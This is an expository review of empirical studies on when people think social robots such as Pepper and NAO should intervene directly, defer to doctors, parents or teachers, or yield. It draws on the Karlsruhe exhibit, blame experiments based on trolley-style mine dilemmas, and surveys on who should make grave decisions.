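# Public judgements about whether social robots should act directly or defer to humans

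## The question and how researchers measure it

Social robots are machines designed to interact with people in everyday settings such as homes, hospitals, schools and shops. Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, limits the term to robots that have a body, communicate with people on purpose and provide a service, which excludes on-screen avatars. Examples include Pepper, a wheeled humanoid about as tall as a seven-year-old, and NAO, a walking humanoid half that height. As these robots take on care and supervision, they will face situations in which somebody has to decide something for, or against, the person in front of them.

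Suppose a robot in a patient's home brings her a pill at the time her doctor set, and she refuses it. The robot could insist, say by blocking the television until she takes the pill. It could report the refusal to the doctor and let the doctor decide what to do next. Or it could accept her refusal and put the pill away.

Insisting is a form of acting directly, in which the robot intervenes or makes the decision itself without waiting for a person. Reporting to the doctor is deferring, which means handing the decision to someone other than the person affected, such as a doctor, a parent or a teacher. Putting the pill away is yielding, which means accepting the choice of the person affected. These categories are not entirely distinct. A robot that merely asks a second time has hardly taken the decision away from the patient, and a robot that reports her refusal has passed on something she may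 have wanted to keep private.

The same terms apply to a case that Torras takes from the robot ethicists Sharkey and Sharkey, in which a child is about to run into heavy traffic and a robot could stop her. The robot would act directly by grabbing her, defer by calling her parents, or yield by letting her run. Yielding is a serious option with an adult patient but not here, because adults do not normally leave that choice to a small child.

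Public judgements about such cases are evidence of what people find acceptable, but they do not establish what is ethically right or show what robots can do. For example, people can approve of a rescue that no current robot could perform.

### When the humans disagree

A rule that robots should defer to humans does not settle what a robot should do when a doctor and a patient disagree. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues built their experiments in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023) on this conflict. They used a vignette, a short situation whose details researchers vary to see how judgements change. A doctor has ordered a nurse to make sure a patient takes a medicine, but the patient refuses. The nurse, who is a human in some versions and a robot in others, either follows the order by medicating the patient by force or disobeys it by respecting the refusal.

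People other than these two can also have a claim on the robot. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017), imagine a robot attendant in the common room of a senior centre. One resident, who has come to confide in the robot, starts bringing in sugary food that the resident's family and medical providers have asked the centre to keep away from them. Staff rely on the robot to enforce the house rules and report signs of distress. Then the resident asks it to stay late for a confidential talk about their treatment. Ownership is a further complication, because a care robot may belong to the patient, to the hospital that sent it home with her, or to a relative who wants to keep an eye on her (Robohub, *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?*, 2015).

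Arnold and Scheutz mention a stock reply to incompatible commands, in which the robot names the person it has authority to follow on the issue. This determines what the robot does next, but someone must already have chosen that person, and researchers can also ask the public who it should be.

### Safety, autonomy, dignity and efficiency

In *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026) asked passers-by in Karlsruhe, Germany, about four robot dilemmas, partly to see how people weigh safety, autonomy, dignity and efficiency. The researchers did not define these four terms, most of which have more than one sense in the literature.

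*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) provides a useful list to check them against. The researchers searched four databases for work on social robots and ethics from 2006 to 2023 and narrowed 2,079 records to 43 publications, 24 of them on healthcare and only 5 on education. They extracted 235 passages, sorted them by theme, and took the result to two online focus groups of experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology. (Six experts agreed to take part, but the paper lists only five across the two groups.) After the experts moved some items and renamed others, the list had 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. The publications came from authors in North America and Western Europe, and no one was recruited to the groups as a patient, parent or teacher. So the list is a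 guide to what may be at stake between a person and a robot, but it doesn't show how the public ranks those things.

Abbo and colleagues treat safety as one topic under welfare and take it to mean that the robot does not harm its user. For the dilemmas, safety also has to include protection from harm of any origin. The child in the road is in danger from cars and the patient from her illness, and a robot that stands still injures neither of them itself. A related term in medicine is beneficence, which means acting for a person's good. Laakasuo and colleagues list it as one of four standard principles of medical ethics, along with respect for autonomy, avoidance of harm, and justice.

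Autonomy is a person's freedom to make their own decisions. Abbo and colleagues define it more narrowly, as thinking and deciding without outside influence, which manipulation and emotional dependence can undermine. They treat physical freedom as part of "agency", where they include a requirement that a robot never constrain or force its user. Under these definitions, a robot that coaxes the patient into swallowing the pill threatens her autonomy, while a robot that holds her arm threatens her agency. The medication studies don't make this distinction and treat force as a violation of autonomy. Engineers also use "autonomy" to mean a robot's capacity to work without supervision, for which "robot autonomy" is a less ambiguous term.

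Dignity is respect for a person's worth and self-image. Abbo and colleagues place three topics under it: trickery, such as a robot feigning feelings; degradation, since an elderly person may find it humiliating to have a machine rather than a human carer help with personal tasks; and honesty about the robot's artificial nature. Torras defines dignity more broadly, and objects under the same heading to robots that touch people or impose behaviour on them without first informing and consulting them. Torras also discusses the right to refuse treatment under dignity, though most medical writers would put it under autonomy. Different researchers could therefore classify a remark like "it's her body" under either dignity or autonomy.

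Efficiency, meaning getting something done with less time, effort or staff, is not among the 26 topics, although two of the Karlsruhe dilemmas raise it. In one, a long queue waits behind an elderly woman looking for change, and in the other, a hospital is short of resources in a pandemic. Efficiency may be missing because Abbo and colleagues looked for concerns that arise between a robot and its user, whereas saving time at a checkout mostly benefits the people waiting behind the woman.

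### The instruments

The simplest instrument is a forced choice between two actions. For the child in the road, Mital and colleagues asked visitors whether Pepper should stop the child immediately or inform the parents. Anyone can answer that in seconds, but respondents can only choose between the options the researchers provide. None of the four pairs in Karlsruhe included yielding. At the checkout, for example, Pepper could help the woman pay or ask other customers to help her, but it could not leave her to find her own change.

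A list of permissible actions gives respondents more options. Researchers describe a patient's refusal, list a dozen things a robot might do, from asking again to physical restraint, and have respondents tick every one they would allow. The answers can show support for intermediate actions. But if a respondent ticks both "ask again" and "inform the doctor", researchers learn that she would tolerate both, not which she would choose.

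Ratings measure how acceptable people find a decision-maker or an action. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked participants about either a human driver or a computer program making life-and-death driving decisions. Participants rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that it is appropriate for this decision-maker to make these decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it should be forbidden from making them. The researchers reversed the scores for the "forbidden" statement before combining the answers. Laakasuo and colleagues used ten statements rated from 1 to 7, such as that the nurse's actions were necessary, morally right, insensitive or inhumane.

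Using several statements reduces the effect of any single word's peculiarities, provided the answers are correlated. Researchers check this with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the items become more consistent. It was 0.93 and 0.89 for these two scales. An average can still mislead, because a mean of 4 on a 7-point scale may come from a sample where most people answered near the middle or from one split between high and low ratings.

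To measure blame, researchers typically have participants read what the robot did and then ask, "How much blame does the robot deserve?" The question presupposes that a robot can be blamed. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) addressed this in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* by examining separately whether people treat a robot as a moral agent at all, which norms they impose on it, and how much they blame it for breaking them.

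Researchers use open comments and interviews to learn the reasons for people's judgements. An anthropologist working with Laakasuo and colleagues visited nine residential homes in southern Finland, read 30 elderly residents a story about a robot that medicates a patient by force, and let them talk about it. The transcripts ran to 57,000 words. Other researchers use group discussions. SUTD's *Robots Among Us* describes how a team at the Singapore University of Technology and Design invented everyday dilemmas for a fictional library robot that reads to children. In one, a stranger asks to listen in. The team showed people storyboards of 26 such scenes and had them work out together what the robot should do. Open comments, interviews and discussions can bring up options that no researcher thought to list, but they come from few people, and sorting them into themes takes a good deal of judgement.

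### Comparing versions of a story

Many of the claims in this field are comparisons, such as between a robot's decision and a human's, or between a mild illness and a severe one. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version. Bigman and Gray recruited 242 people in the United States and Canada, randomly assigned them to read about either a human driver or a computer program, and compared the two groups' averages. Random assignment means the groups should differ only by chance in everything except the text they read. Since nobody sees both texts, nobody can adjust one answer to look consistent with the other. The drawback is that this design needs a larger sample. Bigman and Gray calculated that they needed 105 people per version for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, which they set at half a standard deviation.

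In a within-subjects design, each participant judges several versions of a scenario, for example the same refusal of medicine with eight different illnesses. Researchers compare each person's answers with one another, so a habit of answering high or low cancels out and fewer participants are needed. However, someone who has just read about a minor illness will judge the next one by comparison, and may guess what the researchers are varying. Shuffling the order spreads that influence across the versions but doesn't remove it.

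Researchers can also vary two things at once. Laakasuo and colleagues varied both whether the nurse was a human or a robot and what the nurse decided, which made four stories, and gave each participant one of them. They needed all four to study human-robot asymmetry, the finding that people judge the same decision differently when a machine makes it than when a human does. With only the robot stories, they could have learned which decision people rate higher, but not whether it mattered that a robot made it. The human stories also let them check whether the gap between ratings of robots and humans is the same size for both decisions.

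### Who should decide, was it right, and who is to blame

If the robot accepted the patient's refusal and she then fell seriously ill, a respondent might think that the clinic should never have left the decision to a robot, that the robot was still right to accept her refusal, and that the clinic is to blame. These views are consistent because they answer different questions: who should decide, whether a given decision was right, and who is to blame for it.

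Laakasuo and colleagues make a similar point using the example of a child, who is the wrong person to make many moral decisions. If adults forced a child to make one and harm followed, people would probably judge the child leniently. Bigman and Gray's statements are about who should decide, while the ten statements about the nurse are mostly about the decision itself, so a robot could score badly on one scale and well on the other.

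Psychologists have found some evidence that people process these questions differently. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, separates them by timing and by the information people use. Norm judgements (permissible, forbidden, obligatory) usually concern an act that nobody has performed yet. Wrongness judgements concern an intentional act already done, and people making them consider the agent's reasons. When people assign blame, they also consider whether the agent caused the outcome, intended it, had a justification, or could have prevented it. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, likewise argue that how people weigh intentions against outcomes depends on whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment.

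One of Malle's examples uses a trolley dilemma, in which switching a runaway train to another track saves several people and lets one die. Researchers asked some participants whether switching was permissible, and 65% said it was. They told other participants that someone had switched the train and asked whether that was morally wrong. Of these, 49% said yes, compared with the 35% or so expected if "wrong" simply meant "not permissible".

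But Malle also reports studies in which ratings of "wrong", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" were almost the same. He suspects that the method hid the differences, because participants rated acts already performed and used graded scales for everything, including permissibility, which people tend to treat as a yes-or-no matter. He concedes that there is still no systematic comparison.

Wording can change answers even within one kind of question. Survey respondents treat "permissible" and "not forbidden" differently, although the two are logically equivalent. "Responsible" is an even bigger problem because it can mean having caused something, having a duty, being capable of moral decisions, or deserving blame. A respondent who calls the doctor responsible for what a robot did may mean any of these.

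Where a vignette ends also matters. In the experiments Malle reviews, blame depended more on the outcome than judgements of wrongness or permissibility did. Participants who read only that the robot accepted the refusal may therefore blame it less than those who also read that the patient died, even if both groups agree on what the robot should have done.

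## Four situations put to passers-by in Karlsruhe

The Karlsruhe exhibit, with its four forced choices between acting and deferring, came out of a project that ran at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) from 2021 to 2025 with funding from the state of Baden-Württemberg. According to *Real-world Lab “Robotic Artificial Intelligence”*, from KIT's Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), one aim was to give a say to people who might use robots or lose out from them, and another was to make the public less wary of the technology. The hosts therefore hoped visitors would warm to robots, though this doesn't discredit the visitors' answers.

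The exhibit stood in a busy pedestrian area during a five-day KIT event. Mital and colleagues do not name the event, but it was very probably the Real:labor Festival of 8–12 July 2025. ITAS's retrospective on the festival, *Science meets society*, mentions a "decision path" about everyday life with robots, which fits the researchers' original plan for a walk between separate stations. Bauer's (2025) notice, *Real:labor Festival*, announced free entry and a family day on the Saturday. The festival also had a real Pepper, with which visitors could learn through play. If this was the event, some people may have met the robot shortly before they judged what it should do.

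### Posters, options and notes

Each situation had its own poster, with a short text and a picture made with the image generator DALL·E. Visitors could choose between two actions, one blue and one orange. They could then write what might follow from their choice on a sticky note of the matching colour and put it on a "consequence board" beside the poster. The venue had too little room for separate stations, so the researchers arranged the posters and boards in a circle around the visitors.

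No staff supervised the participants, who could respond to as many situations as they liked, discuss them with companions, and leave at any time. Nobody told them what Pepper or NAO could do, so they had to guess from the robot's name, its picture and the situation.

| Situation | What the poster described | Robot | Acting directly | Deferring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | A child runs into the road at rush hour while the parents are busy | Pepper | Stop the child immediately | Inform the parents and let them decide |
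| Supermarket | An elderly woman struggles to find change at a busy checkout with a long queue | Pepper | Help her while she pays | Ask other customers to help |
| School fight | Two children start fighting at break, with no staff in sight | NAO | Separate the children immediately | Call a teacher |
| Hospital triage | In a pandemic, a young woman and an elderly man both need care urgently, and resources are scarce | NAO | Decide quickly, for the nursing staff, who gets treated first | Wait for a doctor |

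The supermarket options fit these two headings only loosely, because a robot that asks another customer for help is passing on a chore more than a decision. In the hospital, by contrast, NAO would only decide who goes first and would not treat anybody.

### How much the notes can support

Visitors left 65 notes. Many people did not follow the colour code consistently, so Mital and colleagues could not count how many chose each action, and they report no percentages. The number of people is also unknown, since one visitor could write several notes and a family could write one together. The researchers do not say how many notes each situation received, though an even split would be about 16. They sorted the notes into themes without reporting how many people did the sorting, and they quote only single words from the notes in their findings. They say that "many" visitors held certain views,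 which could mean six notes or twenty.

They collected no demographic data either. They describe the passers-by as a diverse crowd that included families, older adults and young people, but did not record which of these people wrote notes. People who stop at a robotics display during a science event are probably more interested in robots than the general public. The notes stayed on the boards, so later visitors could read earlier ones before adding their own.

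The paper is a late-breaking report from HRI, the main annual conference on human-robot interaction. According to HRI 2026's *Late Breaking Reports*, these reports present early-stage results in two to four pages, and reviewers assess them with a brief questionnaire. The exhibit is therefore a decent source for the kinds of reasons people give, but a poor one for how common each reason is.

### What visitors wrote

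Opinion seems to have been clearest about the child in traffic. Many visitors wanted the robot to step in at once. They stressed the urgency and the danger, and put saving a life ahead of possible property damage and the parents' responsibility for their child.

Visitors hesitated more over the school fight. They suggested that the robot watch, give a verbal warning or fetch an adult. Only fetching an adult was on the poster, so a count of blue and orange notes would have missed the other two suggestions.

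Mital and colleagues interpret the hesitation as discomfort with leaving social judgement to machines. However, they describe the children as "roughhousing" in their findings, while the children "begin fighting" in their English translation of the poster. If visitors took the scene for rough play, they may have doubted that anyone needed to intervene and might have given the same advice to a passing adult.

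A second theme was how robots' help might affect people over time. Some visitors feared that relying on robots would weaken people's ability to solve problems and their sense of obligation to others, make them passive or "lazy", and reduce their human contact. Others welcomed the help, especially for people who are overloaded, disabled or under stress.

The researchers do not tie these notes to a particular situation or report the supermarket answers separately. Such worries seem to fit the checkout best, because customers who would have helped the woman may stand by while Pepper does it, but that is a guess. If it is right, the reason for Pepper to ask other customers is that it gets people to help each other, which has little to do with who would judge better.

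In their notes on the hospital situation, some visitors insisted that all lives are equal and that the robot should try to save both patients, which neither option allowed. Others asked who decides a person's "value", and whether anyone can delegate such a choice. A few proposed criteria, such as a patient's contribution to society or role in a family. Several objected to the robot deciding and regarded life-and-death choices as inherently human.

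Of these groups, only the last clearly answered the question on the poster. Visitors who proposed a criterion might have accepted a robot applying it, and those who wanted both patients saved left open who should choose if that was impossible. The exhibit therefore shows that several people rejected letting a robot choose between patients, but not that most did. Researchers have tested the same view more rigorously in experiments on machine medical decisions. The poster may also have encouraged the rejection. It gave the patients' age and sex but nothing about their condition beyond their shared urgency, so visitors had no medical reason to prefer either one, and any choice would have looked like a ranking of lives.

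Mital and colleagues conclude that visitors balanced efficiency against dignity, human judgement and relationships. The notes support a weak version of this, since visitors raised all four concerns. But nobody asked them to rank these values, and the researchers report few direct trade-offs apart from the priority of the child's life over property.

### Why stakes alone do not explain the answers

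Mital and colleagues present it as an established finding that people expect robots to respond quickly and on their own in dangerous or urgent situations, and often to defer to human judgement when the risk is lower. They cite *Socially Assistive Robots as Decision Makers in the Wild* (Ahmed, Cosio and colleagues, 2023), which reports on five design workshops with 30 participants about a robot companion for nature visits.

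In one concept from those workshops, the robot scans a frozen lake and advises its user not to walk on it. The user goes anyway, and the robot respects the choice and stops bringing it up. When the user falls in and starts to drown, the robot throws a buoy and drags them ashore. This roughly matches the rule, although before the accident the robot defers only to the user. But a small group invented this story while designing a robot, and Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether people in general would want the robot to behave this way.

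The rule also does not explain the exhibit's hospital case, where lives are at risk as they are in the traffic case. If higher stakes made people readier to let a robot act, the hospital notes should have resembled the traffic notes, and if higher stakes made people keep decisions for humans, visitors should have wanted Pepper to inform the parents. Neither happened. Visitors were more hesitant about the school fight than about the traffic case, as the rule predicts, since less is at stake in the fight.

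Visitors could skip situations, so some of the contrast could come from differences between the people who wrote about the hospital and those who wrote about the child. This seems unlikely to explain all of the contrast, since most people would want a child pulled out of traffic, but the data can't rule it out.

Mital and colleagues propose that acceptance depends on risk and on how well people think the robot can interpret the situation. The danger to a child in front of moving cars is easy to recognise, but a scuffle between two children is harder to interpret because the robot has to tell a fight from a game. The explanation fits those two cases well but the hospital case less well. Visitors who regarded the choice between patients as inherently human would still have objected if NAO could diagnose perfectly.

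### What else differs between the four cases

The situations differ in their stakes and in at least five other ways that could affect people's judgements. Some of the entries below are inferences, because the posters were short.

| Feature | Traffic | Supermarket | School fight | Hospital triage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time available | Seconds | Minutes | Short, but uncertain | Limited, but perhaps enough to wait for a doctor |
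| Right outcome | Clear: the child is out of the road | Clear: the woman manages to pay | Less clear, if the children may be playing | Disputed |
| Physical force by the robot | Probably | No | Yes | No |
| Who would receive the decision | Parents, who are busy | Other customers | A teacher, who is out of sight | A doctor, who has yet to come |
| Robot | Pepper | Pepper | NAO | NAO |

Time is the most obvious possible explanation. A car may hit the child before Pepper has informed the parents, so deferring to them could amount to doing nothing. Waiting for a doctor could also cause harm, but neither patient, as described in the poster, seems likely to die within seconds.

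The clarity of the right outcome would also explain much of the pattern, since everyone wants the child out of the road but visitors disagreed about the patients. Force explains less by itself, because many visitors accepted a robot stopping a child who is running into traffic, which presumably requires physical contact just as separating two children does.

People who want a robot to defer may be expressing trust in the person it would defer to as much as distrust of the robot. A doctor has the training and authority to choose between patients. The parents have authority over their child, but they are busy and know nothing relevant that Pepper doesn't. A visitor who wanted NAO to wait for the doctor might have objected just as strongly to a hospital porter making the choice.

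The two robots also differ in physical ability. Pepper weighs 28 kg and NAO only 5.5 kg, according to the manufacturer's specifications (Aldebaran, *Pepper*; Aldebaran, *NAO 6*). A robot of NAO's size would have trouble pulling two schoolchildren apart. Anyone who knew this had a practical reason to prefer calling a teacher, whatever they thought about robots using force.

Four situations allow only three independent comparisons, which is too few to estimate the separate effects of stakes and five other features, even with more visitors and neater notes. Two of the features coincide exactly, because Pepper appears in both situations where the right outcome is clear and NAO appears in both where it is unclear. If visitors had been more willing to let Pepper act, the reason could have been the robot or the clarity of the outcome.

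Mital and colleagues say they used two robots, Pepper and NAO, to compare embodiments, meaning the robots' physical forms. In their findings, they drop the comparison because the notes did not distinguish Pepper from NAO. Their abstract still lists embodiment among the things that shaped expectations, which the findings do not support.

In *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) surveyed people online in Japan and the United States about two of the five features: the robot's embodiment and its use of force to protect someone from an attacker. Participants accepted the general idea of a robot defending a person this way, with some differences between the countries. Their acceptance may not extend to NAO and the two children, because an attack with no safe retreat is much more serious than a playground scuffle.

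The exhibit also didn't present a human facing the same choice, so it could not measure whether people judge robots and humans differently. For the school fight, the closest comparison is Seassau, Wu and colleagues (2025), who asked about delivery robots that witness violence in the street, using two online questionnaires with 80 and 100 participants. Participants agreed more with a human intervening than with a robot doing so, even though they often thought the robot would be more effective.

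## The view that a robot should act when waiting would cause harm

On this view, a robot has failed if it could have prevented serious harm but didn't, even if it waited in order to consult someone. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so if Pepper spends five seconds telling the parents that their child is in the road, the car comes about 70 metres closer.

Acting by mistake would also do less harm than waiting by mistake. If Pepper grabs a child who would have stopped at the kerb anyway, she gets a fright and her parents may be annoyed, but if it waits and she doesn't stop, she may die. If an unnecessary grab is a thousandth as bad as a death, and the grab works, Pepper should act whenever the chance of a death is above roughly one in a thousand.

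A robot also lacks some of the excuses that people accept from human bystanders, who may freeze in fear or hesitate to risk their own lives.

The argument only works if the robot can recognise the danger and act usefully, and it is weaker when a competent person could decide in time. Within those limits, it is intuitively very appealing. Many visitors in Karlsruhe wanted the robot to stop the child at once, and people can also find it unacceptable for a care robot to do nothing in everyday situations. However, the best-known experiments on the question use a much stranger situation.

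### Blame for letting the train run on

A repairman, or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", is checking the rail system in a coal mine and notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train continues, it will hit a wall and kill them. Switching it to a side rail would save the four but kill one miner working there. The repairman or robot either switches the train or leaves it alone.

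In 2015 Malle and several colleagues reported that people responding to this story blamed the human more than the robot for sacrificing the one miner, and the robot more than the human for letting the four die. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), by Malle and Scheutz, followed this up with three online experiments on paid volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read one version, said whether the decision was morally wrong, and rated blame on a slider from "none at all" to "the most blame possible", apparently scored from 0 to 100.

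The table gives the average blame in the first and third experiments, which had 633 and 423 participants. Where there were pictures, the figures are for a mechanical-looking robot. In the third experiment, the agent could save the four people by dropping a heavy cart onto the track instead of switching the train.

| Experiment | Human acts | Human does nothing | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
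| First, with pictures | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with a picture | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing, but only by 4 to 7 points. For acting, the robot got 16 to 27 points less blame than the human. So the asymmetry in these experiments came mostly from leniency towards a robot that made the sacrifice, and less from anger at one that did nothing.

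These averages probably understate how much people blame robots, though. In the first experiment, roughly a third of the participants who judged a machine said it made no sense to blame one, and such people often set the slider to zero, which lowers the robot's scores for both decisions. When Malle and Scheutz excluded these participants, the asymmetry stayed about the same.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In the first experiment, if there were no real asymmetry, one at least that large would appear by chance about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.014). For the third experiment, Malle and Scheutz report p = 0.031 with text only and p = 0.08 with pictures. The first value seems to be one-sided, since the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.06 on the usual two-sided test. The second experiment, which was the largest with 941 participants, did not replicate the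 effect. People blamed the human 18.1 points more for acting and the robot 13.4 points more. Malle and Scheutz call this a failure to replicate and describe the effect as relatively small.

The asymmetry also depends on wording. In half of the first experiment's stories, the choice was whether to "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of whether to switch it onto the side rail, and in those stories the asymmetry disappeared.

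Later results are more favourable to this view. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) cites work by Scheutz and Malle in which people consistently blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing, but often blamed the two similarly for acting. Komatsu and colleagues found the same pattern in Japan. Malle and Scheutz were involved in nearly all of this work, so a replication by an unconnected group would add a good deal to the evidence.

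None of the three 2016 experiments found a reliable asymmetry in judgements of wrongness. In the third, 24% of participants said it was wrong for the mechanical robot to do nothing and 18% said it was wrong for it to act. For the human, the figures were 20% and 25%. These differences could easily be due to chance. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) also found no overall difference in wrongness when 513 Americans judged a human, a company or a robot that used a polluting fertiliser. Their judgements depended far more on whether the agent knew about the pollution.

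### The robot's appearance

Malle and Scheutz gave participants the same text with a drawing of either a mechanical-looking robot or a humanoid one. Participants judged only the mechanical robot differently from a human. In the first experiment, they blamed it 7.4 points more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed the humanoid 10.3 points less. Pepper and NAO are humanoids, so if this result holds, people may be no more forgiving of them than of a human for intervening at someone's expense.

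That interpretation is tentative because the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11) and the study tested only one design of each type.

The experiments also included a stationary AI with no robot body, and people blamed it in much the same way as the human. If looking like a machine made a sacrifice more acceptable, the effect should have been at least as strong for the AI as for the mechanical robot. Malle and Scheutz say they can't readily explain this, though they suspect that people have no clear picture of an "AI" and fall back on what would be right or wrong in general.

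A team at the University of Helsinki found a different effect of appearance. People judged humanoid robots' decisions in such dilemmas as less ethical than the same decisions by humans or traditional-looking robots, according to Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception*. Both teams found that people judge a robot less leniently when it has a human-like body, but they disagree on whether people then judge it like a human or more harshly than a human.

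### Robots that only advise

Starr and colleagues changed the mine story so that the repairman makes the decision and quickly asks an assistant for an opinion. The assistant, a human or a mechanical-looking robot, recommends either switching the train or leaving it. The researchers recruited 555 people online and excluded those who thought that a robot, or someone merely giving advice, could not properly be blamed. This left 71 to 77 people per version.

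On a scale from 0 to 10, blame for advising inaction averaged 5.3 for the robot and 3.4 for the human. Blame for advising action averaged 4.2 for the robot and 3.3 for the human. The evidence that people blamed the robot more than the human was very strong for inaction and inconclusive for action. The evidence that blame for the robot depended on its advice was also inconclusive, although its two averages differ by about a point.

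The results for trust were clearer. Participants trusted advisers who recommended action more than those who recommended inaction (4.7 against 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 7), whether the adviser was a robot or a human. Participants thus still blamed the robot even though the repairman made the final decision. But they judged the advice before learning whether he took it or what happened next, and the robot could not decline to give an opinion.

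Starr and colleagues explain the results by separating what people think an agent should do from how much they blame it afterwards. In earlier work, people gave similar answers for humans and robots, saying that each should save the four. They then partly excused a human who couldn't bring himself to kill one person to do so, because they understood how hard that would be, but they had less of this sympathy for a robot. If this is right, people apply the same rule about intervening to humans and robots but make fewer allowances for robots.

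*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) offers another explanation. It draws on more than 80 randomised experiments in which people judged machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. If a robot lets four people die, the outcome is worse than if it had acted, and good intentions would do little to excuse it. However, in the three studies reported in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham asked 628 participants about driving, medical and military decisions and found that blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, with no difference between humans and machines.

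### From the mine to everyday rescue

If people blame a robot for not sacrificing one person to save four, it seems they should blame it even more for failing to save a child when doing so would harm nobody. This is probably the best argument for applying the mine experiments to ordinary emergencies. It is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. Acting in the mine means killing somebody, so a participant may object to the killing without objecting to robots that intervene, or accept the killing and still dislike a robot that grabs people.

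The mine story also leaves out the option of deferring to a human. The robot cannot call a supervisor, and if it does nothing, the train runs on. People may judge a robot that calls a teacher to a fight quite differently from one that only watches. The experiments therefore provide some evidence against standing by, but little about deferring. Participants also know exactly what will follow from each decision, while a robot in a playground may not even be able to tell whether it is looking at a fight.

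Even when a robot has to act, people don't always want it to save the most lives. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, in which a rescuer had to choose whom to save after an accident. People judged a robot more favourably when it rescued one innocent victim than when it rescued two people who had caused the accident. In the version that *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* summarises, the accident happened at sea and the two people who caused it were drunk. People accepted either choice from a human lifeguard.

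Another difficulty, raised by Arnold and Scheutz, is that a robot's intervention can displace people who ought to be involved. They suggest that where interests conflict, a robot may need to pull back from the exchange instead of acting in place of the people or institutions concerned. This is reasonable advice for a dispute over diet or treatment, but much less convincing when a car is about to hit someone.

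### Violence in the street

Violence between people tests the view better than the mine scenario does, because someone may get hurt while the robot waits, and it can step in without sacrificing a bystander. In *Should Delivery Robots Intervene if They Witness Civilian or Police Violence?*, Seassau and colleagues asked about robots that encounter violence while working in public streets. They used one questionnaire to ask whether the robots should intervene and a second to ask how. They considered verbal and physical violence, civilian and police aggressors, and wheeled and humanoid robots.

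Participants preferred that a human intervene, even though they often rated the robot as more effective. This preference is hard to reconcile with the view that a robot should act whenever it can prevent harm. If people considered only danger and effectiveness, they should have been at least as willing to send in the robot.

There are several possible reasons why they weren't. A delivery robot is there to carry parcels, and people may not think its owner should police the street. They may worry that it will misread the scene or hurt someone. Or the gap may exist because people admire a passer-by who takes a risk to help a stranger, and a robot takes no comparable risk. The last explanation would not imply that people object to robots stepping in.

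The comparison also shows only that agreement with robot intervention was lower, not that most people opposed it. This is compatible with Cooney and colleagues' finding that people broadly accept a robot defending someone from an attacker. The first study had 80 participants, too few to show much about how the type of violence, the aggressor and the robot's design each affect people's answers.

Participants also preferred some ways of intervening to others, and filming was among the favourites. A robot that films is acting directly, and it can create evidence and may deter the aggressor, but it leaves physical confrontation to people. The Karlsruhe visitors who wanted NAO to give a verbal warning in the school fight also favoured direct action without physical contact. Approval of a robot "intervening" may therefore depend heavily on whether respondents imagine it filming or physically stepping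 in.

Seassau and colleagues argue that police violence needs separate treatment, and that designers should involve the communities that are often victims of violence. Police officers may have legal authority to use force, so a robot that obstructs them could be interfering with a lawful arrest. But a robot deferring to humans in a street assault would usually call the police, and when the aggressor is an officer, that leaves the decision to the aggressor's colleagues. Both acting and deferring are therefore harder to justify than in a civilian assault, even though the danger to the victim could be the same.

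## The view that grave decisions belong to people, and whether a human final say is enough

Many people think that only a human should decide which of two patients gets a hospital's only available bed, even if a machine would choose equally well. One patient goes without a bed either way, whereas nobody loses if a robot such as Pepper pulls a child out of traffic.

People who think grave decisions belong to humans have reasons besides accuracy. They believe that whoever decides should understand what is at stake for the people involved and be able to feel how serious it is to let one of them die. They also want someone who can explain the choice to the family afterwards and take the blame if it was wrong. Bigman and Gray end their paper with a version of this view, writing that when lives are at stake, people seem to want another human, "with a fully human mind", to decide.

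*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, cites interviews with 30 physicians who thought physicians should have the last say and were unwilling to accept an AI's decisions without understanding the reasons for them.

On a strict version of the view, machines should have no part in grave decisions. On a more moderate version, a machine may make a recommendation, but a human makes the final decision. The evidence that people generally prefer humans to decide is strong, but it is less clear that giving a human the final say removes their objections.

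### Who should decide

Bigman and Gray's driving experiment was the first of nine studies of Mechanical Turk users in the United States and Canada. Most of the others used the same design and the same scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how acceptable participants found each decision-maker on average. It also gives the number of participants, including those the researchers later excluded for failing comprehension questions.

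| Decision | Participants | Human | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life-and-death driving decisions | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole for convicted criminals | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery; the child dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Drone strike; four children die | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Same drone strike, reworded | 243 | 2.77 | 1.65 |
| Drone strike, good and bad outcomes combined | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 |
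| Risky surgery; the child recovers | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 |

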